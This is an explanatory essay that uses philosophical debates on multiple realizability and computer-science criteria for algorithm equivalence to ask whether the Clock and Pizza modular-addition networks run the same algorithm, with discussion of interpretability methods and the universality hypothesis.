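# When Different Neural Network Mechanisms Count as the Same Algorithm

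## Functions, mechanisms and levels of description

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Engineers don't write this computation by hand. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the network gives the right answers, and researchers have to work backwards from those numbers to find out how it does so. Researchers who study more than one network soon have to ask whether two networks that do the same task but look different inside are using different algorithms or the same one.

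Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. The dial can have any number of hours. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a dial with 59 positions and compared two that add without error. By their analysis, one network multiplies quantities derived from the two inputs and the other averages the inputs, so they concluded that the networks use different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza respectively. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) used other tools to examine a trained Clock network and a trained Pizza network from the earlier team's public code, and concluded that both run the same algorithm. The disagreement is partly about measurements and partly about what must match for two networks to count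 as adding in the same way, which measurements alone can't settle.

### One state, many realizers

Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar problem since the 1960s. They started from the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that pain is a certain brain state, much as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that a defender of this theory would have to find one physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature is in pain. The state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

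Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that an octopus and a mammal share at least one psychological state, such as hunger, while the physical states behind it differ. One such case would refute the identity theory, because the theory covers every psychological state. He accepted that evolution might have produced the same physical state for pain in every species that feels it, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up nearly identical.

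Multiple realizability is the thesis that one function or psychological state can have physically different realizers, where a realizer is whatever structure fills that role in a given system. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which humans have in virtue of the hippocampus and bees have in virtue of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry presents an argument with two premises: at least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, and a kind that is multiply realizable in this way cannot be identical to any one of its realizers. Together, these premises entail that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

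Putnam dismissed as ad hoc the idea of treating "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state. Jerry Fodor gave a better reason for rejecting it in 1974, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On the standard account of reduction at the time, reducing psychology to physics requires bridge laws, each of which links a psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain has many physical realizers, the physical side of its bridge law is a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that no such list would appear in a genuine law of any physical science. He still held that each particular pain is a physical event, but denied that all pains have to be the same type of physical event.

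In 1969, David Lewis proposed a simpler solution, which was to make the identity relative to a kind of creature. On his view, pain is one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, which is no more contradictory than the winning lottery number changing from week to week. The same may well be true of networks, with addition being one circuit in one architecture and a different circuit in another. But this gives no reason to expect a finding about one architecture to hold in another, which is usually what people were hoping for. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale instead disputed the first premise, arguing that realizers seem to differ in kind only because philosophers describe brains at a finer grain than they describe psychological states.

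Putnam also suggested that pain is a functional state, meaning a state defined purely by its place in a certain kind of table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. It doesn't specify what the states are made of, but it does include the states between input and output, so two systems can match in all their behaviour and still have different tables. Putnam thought that similar behaviour gives some reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

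The clock-face networks cast doubt on even the more modest of those inferences. They give the same answer to every sum, yet competent people still disagree about whether they are organized the same way internally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1988 Putnam himself was arguing that systems in different computational states can share one mental state. If he is right, multiple realizability can occur at two levels, with several procedures for one function and several physical forms for each procedure.

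### Three levels for one clock face

The vision scientist David Marr gave these levels their usual names in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes the hardware that carries out the procedure.

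Take the twelve-hour dial. At the computational level there is only a function, $f(a,b) = (a+b) \bmod 12$, which assigns one right answer to each of 144 pairs of hours (with 12 o'clock standing for zero). Here are some procedures that compute it:

- Start at the first number and step forward one hour at a time, as often as the second number requires.
- Add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract 12 if the total is over 12.
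- Look the pair up in a table with 144 cells.
- Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees an hour, add the angles, and read off the hour.

Ordinary addition, stepping around the dial and looking up a table each get all 144 sums right, so you cannot tell them apart from the answers alone. For 8 + 6, ordinary addition passes through 14, which is not on the dial. Stepping passes through 9, 10, 11, 12 and 1, and the table has no intermediate steps. They also fail differently: a misprint in the table makes one sum wrong, while a stepping procedure that skips 12 gets every sum that crosses 12 wrong. Systems that compute the same function can therefore use different procedures, and knowing the procedure helps predict how a system will fail.

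An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure from inputs to outputs, specified by its intermediate variables and how to compute each of them. Any of the four above could run on brass gears or on a silicon chip. For neural networks, the chip is rarely of interest, because the same chip can run both a Clock network and a Pizza network. The implementation that interpretability researchers care about is the network itself, or the part of it that an algorithm correctly describes.

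Marr's scheme has only one level for algorithms, but people can describe a procedure in more or less detail, and the scheme doesn't specify how much detail is right. For example, someone could add two angles by turning a pointer, or by multiplying sines and cosines and combining the products. These are the same algorithm in a coarse description that treats "add the angles" as a single step, but different algorithms in a finer description that includes how the angles are added.

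### The parts of a network

To put the question to a real network one needs names for its parts. Suppose the network has to add on the twelve-hour dial. Each hour gets an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that hour inside the network, and training sets the values in the list. (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use lists of 128 numbers.) A neuron takes in a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and puts the total through a simple rule. With the common rule known as ReLU, negative totals become zero:

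$$n(x) = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b).$$

A neuron's output is called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations become the inputs to the next layer.

Zhong's networks, like today's language models, are transformers, which also have attention heads. The two numbers in a sum sit at separate positions in the input, and the neuron layers process each position by itself, so the attention heads have to move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position, then adds in a weighted mixture of the information from them. The only architectural difference between the two networks is that the Clock network's heads compute these weights from the input, while the Pizza network's weights are constant.

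Attention heads and neuron layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of its neurons, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can pull out one component's contribution and study it alone.

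The network's final output is a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. If the possible answers are the twelve hours on a clock, there are twelve logits, and the network's answer is the hour with the highest one. Logits hold more information than answers, because two networks can give the same answer when the highest logit leads by a wide margin in one and a narrow margin in the other.

### Circuits, and how to find one

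Most of a network's parts have little to do with any particular task, so researchers look for the part that matters. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that did much to launch this line of work, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Features are directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. Single neurons often make poor units. The essay describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In one circuit, units that detect curves in an image get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer, and the strong positive weights between them trace the shape of the curve.

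Other researchers build circuits from larger pieces. Barez and colleagues allow a node to be a whole attention module or neuron layer as well as a single feature, and they count a circuit for a capability as successful if it recovers the full network's performance on a set of inputs that exercise that capability. The same mechanism can therefore yield a coarse circuit with a handful of nodes or a fine one with hundreds. Two people who compare the same pair of networks but choose different nodes can disagree about whether the circuits match.

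Researchers get evidence that a circuit is responsible for a behavior by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they delete a component, often by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how much performance suffers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used ablations to check their account of a network that learned to combine shuffles of five objects. The network outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible shuffles. According to their account, two mathematical patterns in the logits carry all the useful information and the rest is noise. The two patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and scoring the network on those patterns alone cut its loss on unseen combinations by 70%. Deleting the components that their account treats as essential severely damaged performance. This is unusually clean evidence, partly because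 they already had a precise theory of what to delete.

Ablating a component by setting its output to zero can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. If performance drops, it is then hard to tell whether it dropped because the component mattered or because the rest of the network received abnormal values. Patching reduces this problem by replacing the component's output with one the network produced on another input.

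Suppose you run the twelve-hour network on 3 + 4 and save one component's output. Then you run the network on 8 + 6 and overwrite that component's output with the saved one. If the answer stays at 2, the component probably plays no part in the sum, or else other components compensate for the change. If the answer moves to 7, the component carries the finished total. If it moves to 9, the component carries only the first number, since 3 + 6 = 9, and if it moves to 12, the component carries only the second, since 8 + 4 = 12. Ablation shows that a component matters, but patching can also show what information it holds, which is much closer to what you need to name an algorithm's intermediate variables.

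### The universality hypothesis

This work is slow, and its value depends heavily on how well the results apply to other networks. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If that is right, researchers can learn about many networks by dissecting one carefully, and the small networks they can fully analyze are a guide to the large ones people use. If it is wrong, Chughtai and colleagues argue, the field should put less effort into toy models and more into automated methods that work directly on the models of interest.

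Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis as the last of three openly speculative claims. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They had some evidence for the hypothesis. For instance, they found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully.

Chughtai and colleagues then distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that the features and circuits implementing them in a given model are somewhat arbitrary. Their networks all learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, as in adding hours on a clock face or applying one shuffle after another. One general algorithm described every network they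 studied, but which building blocks a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with the random starting point. They took this as good evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Three years later, Barez and colleagues similarly report that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form, while the case for the strong form rests mostly on measures of representational similarity that recent studies have found to be fragile.

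The survey defines weak universality as convergence on the same algorithms, even when networks encode them in different internal representations. Testing it therefore requires a criterion for when two networks run the same algorithm, and the choice of criterion can make the hypothesis trivially true or trivially false. If every network that adds correctly counts as running the same algorithm, universality is bound to hold. Requiring identical weights would guarantee that it fails, since two separately trained networks almost never have them. A version worth testing has to set a level of detail between these extremes and justify that choice. If the two clock-face networks, the Clock and the Pizza, run different algorithms, then even weak universality fails on about the simplest task anyone has studied. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the two algorithms are the same, and present their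 result as restoring the possibility that the hypothesis is true.

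## The argument from mismatched grain

Two people who disagree about whether a pair of mechanisms is the same may just be using different standards of sameness. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1999) accused philosophers of using a loose standard to compare minds and a strict one to compare brains within the same argument. They called the strictness of a standard its grain. A fine-grained description separates cases that a coarse-grained description groups together.

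Their main example is hunger, which Putnam expected humans and octopuses to share. They had already worked through it in a shorter conference paper of the same name, *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997). A hungry human and a hungry octopus both look for food, but they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. If you ignore all of that and say they are in the same psychological state, but then treat every difference between their nervous systems as important, you will find multiple realization almost everywhere. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

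1. Philosophers use coarse criteria to judge that two creatures share a psychological state.
2. They use fine criteria to judge that the creatures' brain states differ.
3. A comparison is evidence for multiple realization only if it uses the same grain on both sides.
4. With a coarse grain on both sides, the psychological states match and so do the brain states. With a fine grain on both sides, neither match.
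5. So the usual examples are not evidence for multiple realization.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that mental states and brain states correspond once both are described at the same grain. If that claim is false, philosophers have been careless about grain but could still be right that octopuses and humans share mental states despite having different brain states.

Defining psychological states by their inputs and outputs doesn't avoid the problem, because inputs and outputs can also be described at different grains. Bechtel and Mundale point out that the effect of believing it's about to rain can be described broadly, as avoiding getting wet, or narrowly, as looking for an umbrella. Similarly, saying that two neural networks "do the same task" could mean that they give the same answers or the same logits.

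They also complained that philosophers compare states without saying what the comparison is for. Human and octopus hunger may count as the same state for someone studying why animals seek food, but as different states for someone studying how animals find it. On their view, the purpose of a comparison determines the appropriate grain.

### Evidence from brain maps

Bechtel and Mundale based their case on how neuroscientists divide up brains. They regarded the philosopher's "brain state", a complete physical-chemical condition, as something of a fiction. Neuroscientists instead compare activity in the same brain part. The boundaries between parts aren't marked in the brain, so neuroscientists have to decide what counts as the same part.

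Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas, using the types of cell in each area and the thickness of its layers. He drew on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. He worked from anatomy, but his ultimate goal was a theory of function. By 1991, Daniel Felleman and David van Essen had distinguished 32 areas in the visual cortex of the macaque, most of them within just three of Brodmann's areas. Researchers could identify only a minority of the 32 by cell structure, about half by the orderly layout of the visual field across the tissue, and nearly all by patterns of connection. They studied macaques in this way mainly to understand human vision.

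Studies of brain damage depend on similar assumptions. Paul Broca's patient lost articulate speech after damage to part of his left frontal lobe, and the case was interesting because people assumed that the same part does the same job in everyone. Brain-imaging researchers fit each person's brain to common coordinates and average the results. Bechtel and Mundale argue that this method would yield no findings unless human brains had a great deal in common.

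This is good evidence that coarse similarities between brains are useful to neuroscientists, but weaker evidence that brains do their jobs in the same way. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made this objection in a blog post, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*. He noted that a tailpipe is always at the far end of a car's exhaust system, but tailpipes vary widely in structure. Similarly, the visual area V1 could do the same job in every human brain while its wiring varied from person to person. A commenter replied that nobody denies this. Bechtel and Mundale, as he reads them, claim only that neuroscientists presume such cases are rare, and that this presumption works well. Another philosopher, Pete Mandik, added that neuroscientists identify V1 partly by how its cells are organized, which leaves less room for hidden variation than the tailpipe comparison suggests.

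In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, however, Aizawa and Gillett point out that cells in V1 respond to lines at particular angles, and that the arrangement of these preferred angles differs between animals of the same species. Even within one adult animal, a small percentage of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over a few months. They take this as evidence of multiple realization insofar as the differing circuits realize the same psychological property. They admit that nobody can confirm that the circuits do, because neuroscientists don't yet agree on important features of what V1 does. Carrie Figdor's examples from 2010, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are a bigger problem for Bechtel and Mundale because even the location varies. In the scans she discusses, different people use different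 brain areas for the same task, and the same person sometimes uses different areas on different occasions.

The argument also risks circularity. Bechtel and Mundale emphasize that neuroscientists use function to decide where one brain area ends and another begins. Taken to an extreme, this practice would make Bechtel and Mundale's conclusion true by definition. In the comments under his post, Aizawa imagines asking them how they know that a function F has only one realizer, and being told that its realizer is "the part of the brain that does F". Every function has exactly one realizer in that sense, even if no two brains have anything else in common. The worry is reasonable, since *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro 2023) describes Bechtel and Mundale as reviving an argument from Berent Enç, who thought that the interplay between psychology and neuroscience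 virtually guarantees that their categories will end up coinciding. That result would be unsurprising if scientists keep redrawing both sets of categories until they fit.

Brodmann's map largely escapes this objection. He could see cell types and layers under a microscope without knowing what an area did, and he might have found no resemblance between species. Patterns of connection are the same sort of evidence. So the brain maps support Bechtel and Mundale, but only to the extent that researchers can recognize an area by something other than its function.

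### Relatives and strangers

Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objected that Bechtel and Mundale's evidence was irrelevant because it came from homologous brain structures. Biologists call a trait homologous when two species inherited it from a common ancestor, and homoplasious when it arose separately in each. Humans and macaques would have similar visual areas even if there were a dozen other ways to see, because they inherited those areas from the same ancestor. To find out whether there are other ways to see, you need animals that evolved vision separately.

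The same objection applies to research on networks. Two models with the same architecture and training data might have the same circuit because the task requires it, or just because they were built and trained alike. Finding the circuit in models that have only the task in common is much better evidence that the task requires it.

Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he held that anyone who claims to have found multiple realization must show both that the physical states differ in type and that the functions are identical. Bechtel and Mundale had disputed that the physical states differ, while Couch disputed that the functions are identical, using the eyes of primates and octopuses. These eyes evolved separately, so they are the kind of case Kim asked for. They have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different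 ways. As a result, they differ in which light they respond to and how quickly, so their functions are similar but not identical.

Couch's reply works because people have measured what each eye does. It would be much less convincing as a general policy, and Bechtel and Mundale come close to making it one. When brain activity differs but the mental states seem the same, they write, the usual reason is that nobody has described the mental states finely enough. They may often be right, but if they can always say this, no discovery could count against their view.

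### What "the same grain" could mean

Grains can be matched only if brain states have them, and Aizawa couldn't see what these would be. In another post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, he grants that psychological kinds nest inside one another, as trichromatic vision is a kind of color vision and color vision is a kind of vision. It's much less clear what should nest in the brain, since V1 is a part of the visual cortex rather than a kind of visual cortex.

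Mandik suggested pairing each psychological kind with a kind of neural processing. Seeing would go with processing beyond the retina, recognizing objects by sight with processing in one pathway, and recognizing them by color with processing in one area of that pathway. Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale need neural kinds both broader and narrower than these, including one that covers hunger in both humans and octopuses and another that covers only one person's hunger at one moment.

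Within a single system, there is a precise way to say that one description is coarser than another. Treat a description as a rule $d$ that gives a label to every state $s$ the system can be in. Then $d$ is coarser than another description $d'$ if you can always work out the first label from the second, but not the other way round:

$$d(s) = g(d'(s)) \quad \text{for some rule } g.$$

On a twelve-hour dial, for example, "odd or even" is coarser than the hour itself. The definition works for brain states too, so it answers part of Aizawa's question. But it only compares descriptions of the same set of states, and it leaves many of those unranked. It doesn't rank "odd or even" against "up to six or after six", because you can't work out either one from the other. Three and four, for instance, are both in the first half of the dial, but one is odd and the other is even. Yet it's natural to say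 that the two descriptions have the same grain, since both sort the hours into two groups of six.

Zerilli (2017), in *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies*, argues that nobody can follow Bechtel and Mundale's advice to keep the grain constant, and that the advice misleadingly suggests that following it would virtually guarantee mind-brain identity. The dial illustrates both problems. Descriptions of hunger and descriptions of neurons sort different things, and there is no common unit for how finely they sort. Even if we invented one, such as the number of groups, two descriptions with the same number of groups could still cut across each other, as the two ways of sorting the hours do.

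For networks, there is a stronger counterexample. Take a ReLU neuron whose weighted inputs and constant add up to $z$. Suppose you double all the incoming weights and the constant, then halve every weight $v$ that later components apply to the neuron's output. The neuron's effect on those components is

$$\tfrac{v}{2}\,\max(0,\,2z) \;=\; v\,\max(0,\,z),$$

which is what it was before. You could do this to any selection of neurons, so a layer of 500 neurons gives you $2^{500}$ networks with different weights and identical logits on every possible input. Bechtel and Mundale could say of two brains that nobody had looked closely enough at what they do. They couldn't say that here, because these networks' outputs are provably the same. So if "fine grain" means individual weights on one side and exact outputs on the other, it's false that differences in mechanism always come with differences in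 function.

The doubled weights are a real difference, but they don't affect how the network works, so nobody would call this an interesting discovery of $2^{500}$ ways to add. We still need a way to tell which differences do. Zerilli likewise thinks that multiple realization requires a principled method for judging differences, rather than a matching of grains.

### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro had proposed such a method in 2000. A difference between two realizers counts, he said, only if it affects how they contribute to the capacity in question. He and Thomas Polger later expanded this into four conditions in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), which Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, sets out. In plainer words, two things realize one function in different ways only if:

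- the science that studies the function puts them in the same kind;
- the science that studies the mechanisms puts them in different kinds;
- the features that make the mechanisms different are among the features by which they perform the shared function;
- the difference between the mechanisms is more than the counterpart of some smaller difference in what they do.

Shapiro's example was corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one are both rigid enough to pull a cork and do it in the same way, so this is not multiple realization. A waiter's corkscrew uses a lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two toothed arms that raise the screw when you push them down. These two pull the cork in different ways, so they are multiple realizations. Like the aluminum corkscrew, the network with doubled weights does not count as a different realization.

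The corkscrews also show why the demand for matching grains was too strong. The waiter's and winged corkscrews use levers in different ways, and someone repairing one would need to know which it was. This remains true even if we ignore the difference and group them together as "devices that pull corks with levers". Polger and Shapiro's conditions let a broad functional category include finely distinguished mechanisms, as long as the distinctions concern how the mechanisms do the job.

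The condition about smaller differences in function is harder to apply. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the visual input of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Polger and Shapiro deny that this is a case of one function in two kinds of tissue, because the rewired ferrets see significantly worse than normal ones. On their view, the unusual brains account for the unusual vision, and there is no further difference in how the animals achieve the same thing. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks this condition is too strict. Living systems often maintain a function while its underlying mechanisms change, and she worries that the condition would rule out many of these cases.

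Polger and Shapiro have given different verdicts on whether camera eyes and compound eyes are a case of multiple realization. A camera eye, like a human's, forms an image with a single lens, while a compound eye, like a fly's, uses many small units that face in different directions. In a 2012 paper, they denied that the eyes qualify, because the eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely, since they have different pigments and are sensitive to different ranges of light. In the 2016 book, however, they accept the eyes as a genuine case. One way to reconcile the verdicts is to consider the pigments and the optics separately. The pigments explain why the eyes respond to different light, which is a difference in function. The optics explain how each eye gets information about where light is coming from, which is a function they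 share. If that's right, it makes little sense to ask whether two mechanisms differ "overall", without naming a particular difference and a particular function.

Philosophers also disagree about how often mechanisms pass this test. Polger and Shapiro think that multiple realization is fairly rare. Fang accepts their conditions but combines them with a different account of realization, and argues that cases are not hard to find in biology. Couch raises the more basic objection that Polger and Shapiro sometimes use scientists' categories to decide which differences are relevant and sometimes use the explanation of the function. Only the explanation is available for networks, because interpretability researchers have no agreed list of kinds of circuit, whereas neuroscientists have had more than a century to sort brain areas into kinds.

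### Applying the argument to networks

The open question about multiple realization in neural networks is when two different circuits count as the same algorithm. The fact that networks are software and can run on many kinds of hardware doesn't answer it. Polger and Shapiro suspect that much of multiple realization's popularity in the philosophy of mind comes from this kind of reasoning about software, and they deny that a process must have many realizers just because it is a computation.

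*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) suggests a better reason to expect different mechanisms in small networks. Cao argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the functions of a whole brain are so complex and entangled that few other physical systems could match them. She is less skeptical that different systems could share a very specific capacity that they only have to display under restricted conditions, because fewer of their properties matter. Adding hours on a clock face is a very specific capacity, so by her reasoning it wouldn't be surprising if there were several ways to do it. This is speculative, but small networks could then be a poor guide to how much variety there is in large ones, which have to use the same components for many tasks at once.

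Researchers can test claims about grain in neural networks, whereas philosophers could only guess whether human and octopus hunger would match under some suitable description of the brain. Anyone who has a network's weights can read them all, run the network on any input, and change one component while keeping the others fixed. A researcher who thinks two circuits match can therefore write down the coarse description meant to cover both and check whether it predicts what happens when she changes parts of each.

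This also helps with the problem of circularity. "The part of the network that adds" is a coarse description that fits a circuit that uses a lookup table just as well as one that turns a pointer. But it predicts only that the circuit will give the right answers. Shapiro called generalizations of this sort "numbingly dull", giving as an example that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

Compare that with the claim that each network combines the two hours into a single angle and then reads the answer from that angle. Suppose you run one of the networks on 10 + 7 and patch the activations that supposedly hold the angle with the ones from 2 + 2. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 5 to 4. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong about that network, however well it adds. (To run such a test, you need a rule that says which activations stand for the angle. Researchers call this an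 abstraction map, and one that is too permissive can make the description trivial again.)

Suppose two networks get every sum on the twelve-hour dial right, and a researcher reports that their circuits differ. Further work could lead to any of four conclusions.

*The difference vanishes under a coarser description.* One network might use twenty neurons to represent the angle while the other uses thirty, with different weights. If a description in terms of angles correctly predicts the effects of interventions in both networks, then the circuits differ only in how they carry out the steps of one procedure. Bechtel and Mundale expected to find this in brains. The intervention test is needed because a vague enough description will make any two circuits look the same.

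*The researcher measured the difference incorrectly at the grain she chose.* Suppose she reports that a group of neurons in one network responds only to the first number, while the corresponding group in the other responds to both. If she always set the second number to 3 when she tested the first network, she couldn't see whether it mattered. When she tries all 144 sums, she may find that both groups respond to both numbers. In that case, the difference she reported never existed, and she doesn't need a coarser description to remove it.

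*The difference comes from the method of finding circuits.* Felleman and van Essen's macaque map also depended on the method, since they would have drawn far fewer borders from cell structure alone. In a network, one researcher might delete components by setting them to zero and another by setting them to their average, and each might keep the components that matter under that method. Both could report their results accurately and still find different circuits. Researchers can check for this by using both methods on both networks. If the two methods disagree about one network as much as the original reports disagreed about two, there is no reason to think the networks differ.

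*The difference survives.* In this case, the researcher has measured both networks correctly and with the same method, and the difference affects how they add. For example, one network might compute the ordinary total, 17 for 10 + 7, while the other represents only positions on the dial. Replacing the intermediate value would then have different effects in the two networks. The description in terms of angles would fail for one of them, and any description loose enough to cover both would not predict those effects. The two networks differ as the waiter's and winged corkscrews do.

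Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm can also depend on what the researcher wants to know. If both networks add angles but use different arithmetic, she may be able to ignore the arithmetic when predicting what happens after she replaces the total, but she can't safely ignore it when predicting which sums each network will get wrong after losing a few neurons.

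## What makes two procedures the same algorithm

Computer scientists have no agreed test for whether two programs are the same algorithm, even though programs should be easier to compare than brains or neural networks because a programmer writes out every step. This matters for the clock-face networks because one argument that they share an algorithm relies on an analogy with ordinary programs. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) liken the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, one with a queue and the other with a linked list.

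Breadth-first search visits the points on a map in order of their distance from a starting point. Suppose the points are railway stations, and that A connects to B and C, which both connect to D. The program keeps a waiting line of stations. At each step it removes the front station and adds that station's neighbors to the back, skipping any that have already been in the line. If it starts from A, the line holds A, then B and C, then C and D, then D, then nothing.

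A queue is a waiting line in which the first item to enter is the first to leave. A linked list is one way to store such a line in memory, so a single program can use both. One program might store the line in a row of numbered memory cells, while another stores it in a linked list, where each entry includes the address of the next. Most programmers would call these the same algorithm, but they could mean several things by that.

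### Five criteria

Here are some possible meanings, roughly from coarse to fine:

1. *Same function.* The programs give the same output for every input.
2. *Same function and same growth in cost.* The programs also have costs that stay within a constant factor of each other. If $C_1(n)$ and $C_2(n)$ are their costs on the worst input of size $n$, there are positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that $a\,C_1(n) \le C_2(n) \le b\,C_1(n)$ for all large $n$.
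3. *Same intermediate variables in the same order (strong equivalence).* On every input, the programs compute the same values for a chosen list of variables, in the same order.
4. *Step-by-step matching of states (bisimulation).* You can pair the states of one program with states of the other so that the starting states for each input form a pair, paired states agree on everything you have chosen to observe, and whenever either program takes a step from a paired state, the other can take one that leads to a paired state again.
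5. *Same text.* The programs are identical, character for character.

The term "strong equivalence" comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he asked when a computer program models how a person thinks rather than only reproducing the person's answers. He counted two programs as strongly equivalent only if both could be written as the same program for one specified machine with a fixed set of basic operations. His definition therefore requires more than matching variables, and it can't be applied until someone specifies the basic operations.

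The two search programs visit the same stations in the same order, so they compute the same function. Both take time proportional to the number of stations plus the number of connections, if the linked-list program keeps track of its last entry. Their waiting lines also have the same contents after each station. The programs match step by step if one step removes a station and adds all its new neighbors, but not if one step is a single write to memory. Adding a station takes two writes in the row of cells (the station and the new position of the back of the line) and three in the linked list, which also has to connect the new entry to the previous one.

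Insertion sort and mergesort are two ways of sorting a list. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. To sort 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort produces 2 4, then 2 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. Mergesort produces 2 4 and 1 3, then merges them. Insertion sort can need as many as $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ items, while Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, proves that mergesort never needs more than $n \log_2 n$, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,024 items, these limits are 523,776 and 10,240 comparisons.

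| Criterion | Search with a row of cells or a linked list | Insertion sort and mergesort |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Same | Same |
| Same function and growth in cost | Same | Different |
| Same intermediate variables in the same order | Same | Different |
| Step-by-step matching of states | Same if one step handles a whole station, different if it is one memory write | Different, unless one step sorts the whole list |
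| Same text | Different | Different |

The criteria can't be strictly ranked from loosest to strictest. Suppose the linked-list program doesn't store the position of its last entry and has to go through the list each time it adds a station. If the starting station has $n$ neighbors, adding them takes about $n^2/2$ moves in total instead of about $n$. The waiting line still has the same contents at every stage, so the two programs match in their intermediate variables but not in how their number of moves grows.

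Most of the criteria also require you to choose which computational resources to measure, which variables to compare, or how much work counts as one step. If you choose no intermediate variables, strong equivalence requires only that the two procedures compute the same function. Comparing the procedures' text leaves less to decide, but then renaming a variable produces a new algorithm, which is absurd.

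### Euclid's method and a pile of exams

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise criterion captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until a division leaves no remainder. For 36 and 10, the remainders are 6, 4 and 2, and the answer is 2 because it divides 4 exactly.

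Euclid used repeated subtraction, which takes 36 down through 26 and 16 to 6 before it reduces the 10. Mathematicians call both this version and the standard one the Euclidean algorithm, even though repeated subtraction is slower and can be used by a child who hasn't learned division. They use the same name for a version that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, whether above or below. The multiple of 10 nearest to 36 is 40, so this version gets 4 and then 2, and never passes through 6. On some inputs it shares no intermediate state with the standard version, so the name can't refer to a particular series of states.

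Comparing the two versions by translating them into the language of a very simple machine can erase a distinction between them, even though the translation adds detail. If the machine writes numbers as rows of tally marks and has no separate operation for division, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program. Blass and colleagues therefore write their examples in a notation that lets a programmer treat division as a single step or spell it out.

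Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program turns a string into a second string, and another turns the second into a third. You could run them in turn and store the middle string, or store nothing and rerun the first program whenever the second needs a character. If each program is fast and uses very little memory, storing the middle string takes time proportional to the length of the input but much more memory than rerunning the first program, which generally takes time proportional to the square of the length. Someone who is short of memory has good reason to treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and short inputs can treat the difference as an implementation detail.

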